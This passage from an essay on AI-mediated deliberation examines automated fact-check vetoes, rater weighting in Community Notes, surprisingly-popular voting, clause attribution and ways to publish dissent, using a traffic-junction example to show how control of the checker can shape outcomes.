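| Panel without references, numbers | 42.7% | 58.1% | 42% |
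| Panel with trusted references, numbers | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Panel without references, scientific claims | 21.1% | 59.5% | 26% |
| Same panel, with accepted claims rechecked against search results | 2.1% | 32.6% | 6% |

Without references, the panel was almost useless for checking numbers because it rejected so many true claims along with the false ones. In the last row, where Zhou and Lin used a deliberately simple keyword search, the panel caught nearly all the false claims but also rejected two thirds of the true ones. If the errors were independent, a statement with five true claims would pass less than 1% of the time.

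A panel of larger models, with 27 to 72 billion parameters, did worse than the small panel on the same kind of scientific claims. Without references, it unanimously accepted 21 of 190 false claims, compared with 10 for the small panel. References also made one kind of error more common. The small panel accepted false claims that contradicted themselves 1.3% of the time without references and 13.8% with them, perhaps because the models mainly compared texts and failed to detect the contradiction.

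Leading models of 2026 would presumably do better than any of these, but the claims were much easier than most political ones because a reference source could settle each of them. On immigration or vaccines, people may dispute which source to trust. In the comparison that Wack and Warren cited, Grok-3 agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the professionals agreed with one another. Hackenburg and colleagues found a closer match on claims from conversations about policy, with a correlation of 0.84 between automated and professional fact-checking. Automated checking in 2026 is therefore good enough to veto a wrong date or a misquoted statistic when a trusted source is available. The evidence doesn't support letting it make the final decision on contested claims, and where experts disagree, agreement with them is a poor measure of its accuracy.

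### A veto in practice

*Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that combines predicted cross-group approval with a veto. GPT-4o mini writes 100 candidate notes based on the notes people have proposed for a post on X. The system vetoes any candidate that uses biased language, speculates, contains a new or broken link, or exceeds 280 characters. A model trained on 2.1 million real ratings then predicts how a random jury of raters would respond, and the Community Notes formula combines the predictions into a score.

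In a test with 42 people, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, participants preferred the AI-written note to the best existing one 75.2% of the time. In a follow-up, they preferred it to a randomly chosen candidate 61.5% of the time, so choosing among the candidates improved the notes beyond what good summarising achieved. The AI-written notes had an average helpfulness score of 0.32, compared with 0.24 for the existing notes. X requires 0.40, and De and colleagues had picked posts for which their model predicted a score above that. Each note had only about five ratings, so the shortfall may not mean much.

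The link check rejected more candidates than any other check, about 8%, usually because the model had cut off part of a link and occasionally because it had invented one. With the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, it rejected 22%. This shows that a simple mechanical check can remove real errors. But De and colleagues measured how helpful people found the notes, not how accurate the notes were, and they left it to future work to check whether a source supports the claim.

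In one example, a note says that President Biden lacks the authority to cancel medical debt unilaterally, "as indicated by" a Supreme Court ruling on student loans. The link works and comes from an existing note, so it passes the checks. None of the checks addresses the legal question of whether a ruling on student loans settles what a president can do about medical debt.

### Learning more from the raters

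If no trusted reference exists, a designer can still try to get better evidence from the people who rate statements. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, changed one term in X's formula. They multiplied a note's helpfulness by each rater's sensitivity, which measures how closely that person's ratings follow notes' helpfulness once the formula has accounted for leniency and viewpoint. Everyone starts at 1, and people whose ratings turn out to be uninformative lose influence. Suppose that, after removing leniency and viewpoint, two raters with a sensitivity of 1.2 each give a note 0.6, and a careless rater with a sensitivity of 0.5 gives it −0.3. The plain average is 0.30, which is too low for X to publish the note. The new method gives

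(1.2 × 0.6 + 1.2 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.3) / (1.2² + 1.2² + 0.5²) = 0.41

which is just high enough. (Both figures ignore the formula's penalties on large scores.)

Goyal and colleagues tested the method on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election. It needed 26 to 40% fewer ratings than the current method to reach the same accuracy, which could help accurate notes appear sooner. When they simulated groups of raters who gave zero to their opponents' best notes, those notes' scores moved 8 to 39% less than under the current method. They also found that weighting raters by how predictable they are, as Alimohammadi and colleagues propose, tends to favour strong partisans.

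But "accuracy" here means closeness to the score that the same method gives after more ratings arrive. Goyal and colleagues point out that this test would miss a model that quickly settles on a wrong answer. They also ran simulations in which they knew each note's true quality. The new method recovered it better, but the good raters in those simulations responded to true quality by design. They argue that an expert who spots a flaw most people miss will gain influence once later ratings confirm it. But if the other raters never learn about the flaw, the expert will look insensitive to quality and lose influence.

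*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a way to find the right answer even when most people are wrong. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and the method selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. The minority who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they also expect to be outnumbered. "No" therefore gets more votes than people predicted, so the method selects it.

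Choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than respondents predict on average, could expose some shared errors that bridging can't. Suppose 65% of drivers and 65% of cyclists say that a junction is safe, and they expect 90% of people to agree. The other 35% of each group have seen the collision records and say that it isn't safe, but they expect 80% of people to say that it is. The average prediction is 0.65 × 90% + 0.35 × 80% = 86.5%. Only 65% say that the junction is safe, so "not safe" is the surprisingly popular answer, although most people in both groups reject it.

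Across 490 questions, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It cut errors by 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. It can't help if nobody knows the truth. It could also go wrong if people misjudge how common a belief is. If 12% of residents believe the council has hidden the records and people expect only 5% to believe it, the rule selects the conspiracy theory.

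Prelec and colleagues recognise that people might manipulate their predictions on controversial topics. Their remedy is an earlier method of Prelec's, the Bayesian truth serum, which pays people for accurate predictions and for answers that turn out to be surprisingly common. The payment for an answer is roughly

log (actual share giving that answer / average predicted share)

In the junction example, "not safe" earns log(35 / 13.5) = 0.95, while "safe" earns log(65 / 86.5) = −0.29. An honest minority can therefore score higher than the majority, whereas X's Rating Impact score rewards people for matching the final outcome. MIT's *Bayesian truth serum* lists projects on medical diagnosis and political forecasting, among others, but none on consensus statements, where people may care more about the result than about the payment.

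### Sources for each clause

Once a statement exists, its readers need some way to check it. The framework in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* traces every clause to the contributions behind it:

1. Software divides the statement into short clauses.
2. A language model scores how similar each clause is to each participant's contribution.
3. The system removes a contribution, writes the statement again and checks whether the clause changes. This helps to separate real influence from mere resemblance.
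4. The system adds any cases where participants cited one another and gives each link a confidence score.

A reader might learn that contributions 47 and 92 probably influenced a clause (confidence 0.78). Participants could challenge clauses that misrepresent them. In the paper's invented example, 12 of 200 people in a transport debate want wheelchair-accessible vehicles, but the draft mentions only "inclusive design". One of the 12 challenges the clause, and the system offers more specific wording. Such challenges are a good defence against vagueness if people have time to make them. The paper acknowledges that people with more time and digital skill may dominate the challenges, and it reports no trial of the framework.

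This method would have flagged the claim in one of the early house-price statements that subsidies would reduce the number of empty properties, because no participant had made it. But it would not flag a false claim that five residents had made. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) describes a system for formal certification that instead links each claim to the evidence for it and to the human reviewer who approved it. A mediator could link each claim to both the participants who made it and the evidence for it. Readers of the claim "the junction had twelve serious collisions last year" would then see which residents raised the point and which police record supports it. They could also see when a claim has many supporters but no evidence.

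### Publishing disagreement

If the facts don't support a common statement, a system can report the disagreement instead. *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) treats failure to agree as a result worth explaining. Its system creates AI agents with different backgrounds and values to debate a policy. Agents must quote the argument they object to, and an agent that doesn't answer an objection concedes it. The final report gives the reasons for each position and assesses the proposals against several value systems and against indicators such as the UN Sustainable Development Goals.

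This design removes the reward for vague wording, because the agents don't have to approve a common text. The rule on unanswered objections makes it harder to ignore an awkward fact if an agent raises it. But an agent could also win with a false objection that nobody knows how to answer. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues published no measured results, and say the output is no substitute for consulting the public.

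*Living constitutions* (2026), on documents that set out how an AI model should behave, proposes a similar rule for human groups. A contested provision gets one or more minority wordings alongside its main wording only if people still disagree after informed deliberation and the disagreement isn't due to missing information. Under this rule, a consensus statement would record different views on how much delay is acceptable to save a life, but not on how many collisions the police recorded.

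The form in which readers see dissent probably matters too. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) cites research in which a single dissenting AI adviser made people less likely to conform, while wider disagreement confused them. Dissent is common even on questions with a clear answer. If 14 advisers are each right 70% of the time and judge independently, at least two will be on each side about 95% of the time. Readers would therefore learn little from a statement that only reported that some people disagreed. They would need the dissenters' reasons and evidence.

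### Who decides what the facts are

The main objection to all of these designs is that whoever chooses the facts can decide the outcome. Suppose the council wants to leave the junction as it is and supplies the official count of two serious collisions a year. Cyclists say there are twelve, but the riders in ten of them never called the police. A checker that relies on police records would reject the cyclists' claim, although it is true. Participants would then receive a statement that the junction is fairly safe, and both camps might approve it because they trust the check.

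Sometimes the disagreement is about whether to trust the source, as it may be in the second division that Andreou and Sirivianos found among raters on X. If residents disagree about whether to believe the health agency, a veto based on the agency's figures decides the dispute for one side before anyone votes. It could also prevent a group from ever correcting the agency's mistakes. Goyal and colleagues argue that giving some raters' ratings more weight is legitimate because rating notes is a way of gathering information, not a vote. That seems right for a collision count, but less so for deciding which facts are important enough to include.

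A mediator without the constraint still isn't neutral, because its factual claims come from the drafting model's training and the participants' beliefs, and nobody has to defend them. Designers can also limit the checker's power in several ways.

Each side could choose its own checker. Suppose the drivers' checker rejects only 50% of false claims that please drivers, while the cyclists' checker rejects 95% of them. Suppose also that the drivers' checker wrongly rejects 30% of true claims that drivers dislike, while the cyclists' checker wrongly rejects 5% of them. If the two judge independently, the results depend on who can veto a claim.

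| Rule | False claims that get through | True claims that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Either checker can veto | 2.5% | 66.5% |
| Both must agree to veto | 52.5% | 98.5% |

Neither rule is clearly better. A compromise is to remove a claim when both checkers reject it and mark it as disputed when only one does. This amounts to bridging between checkers, so it would still miss errors they share. But two people with a day to read the records are less likely to share an error than residents who rate a paragraph in a minute.

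Another safeguard is to have the checker publish its reasons and sources and to let participants appeal its rulings. The cyclists, for example, could produce hospital records or photographs. An appeal only helps if someone other than the original checker can overturn the ruling. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* suggests that objections from 20% of active participants should force a reconsideration, and that every challenge should be recorded for later audit. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* also calls for AI summaries of public input to be traceable and open to challenge by the people they represent.

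Designers could also restrict the veto to claims that a document or measurement can settle, such as dates, counts and the provisions of a law. The checker would then not rule on value judgements or most forecasts. But the veto would also not cover the most important claim about the junction, which is how many collisions a roundabout would prevent. For such claims, the statement could give the range of estimates and the source of each.

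Attributing a disputed figure to its source can make it acceptable to both sides. "Police recorded two serious collisions last year" is true even if people doubt that the police record every collision, and the statement can also include the cyclists' count of twelve, with its source. But a mediator could also use attribution to get falsehoods past a checker. "Many residents believe the junction is safe" may be true even when the junction is dangerous. The checker would have to test whether the belief is true, as well as whether residents hold it, and require the statement to include any good evidence against the belief.
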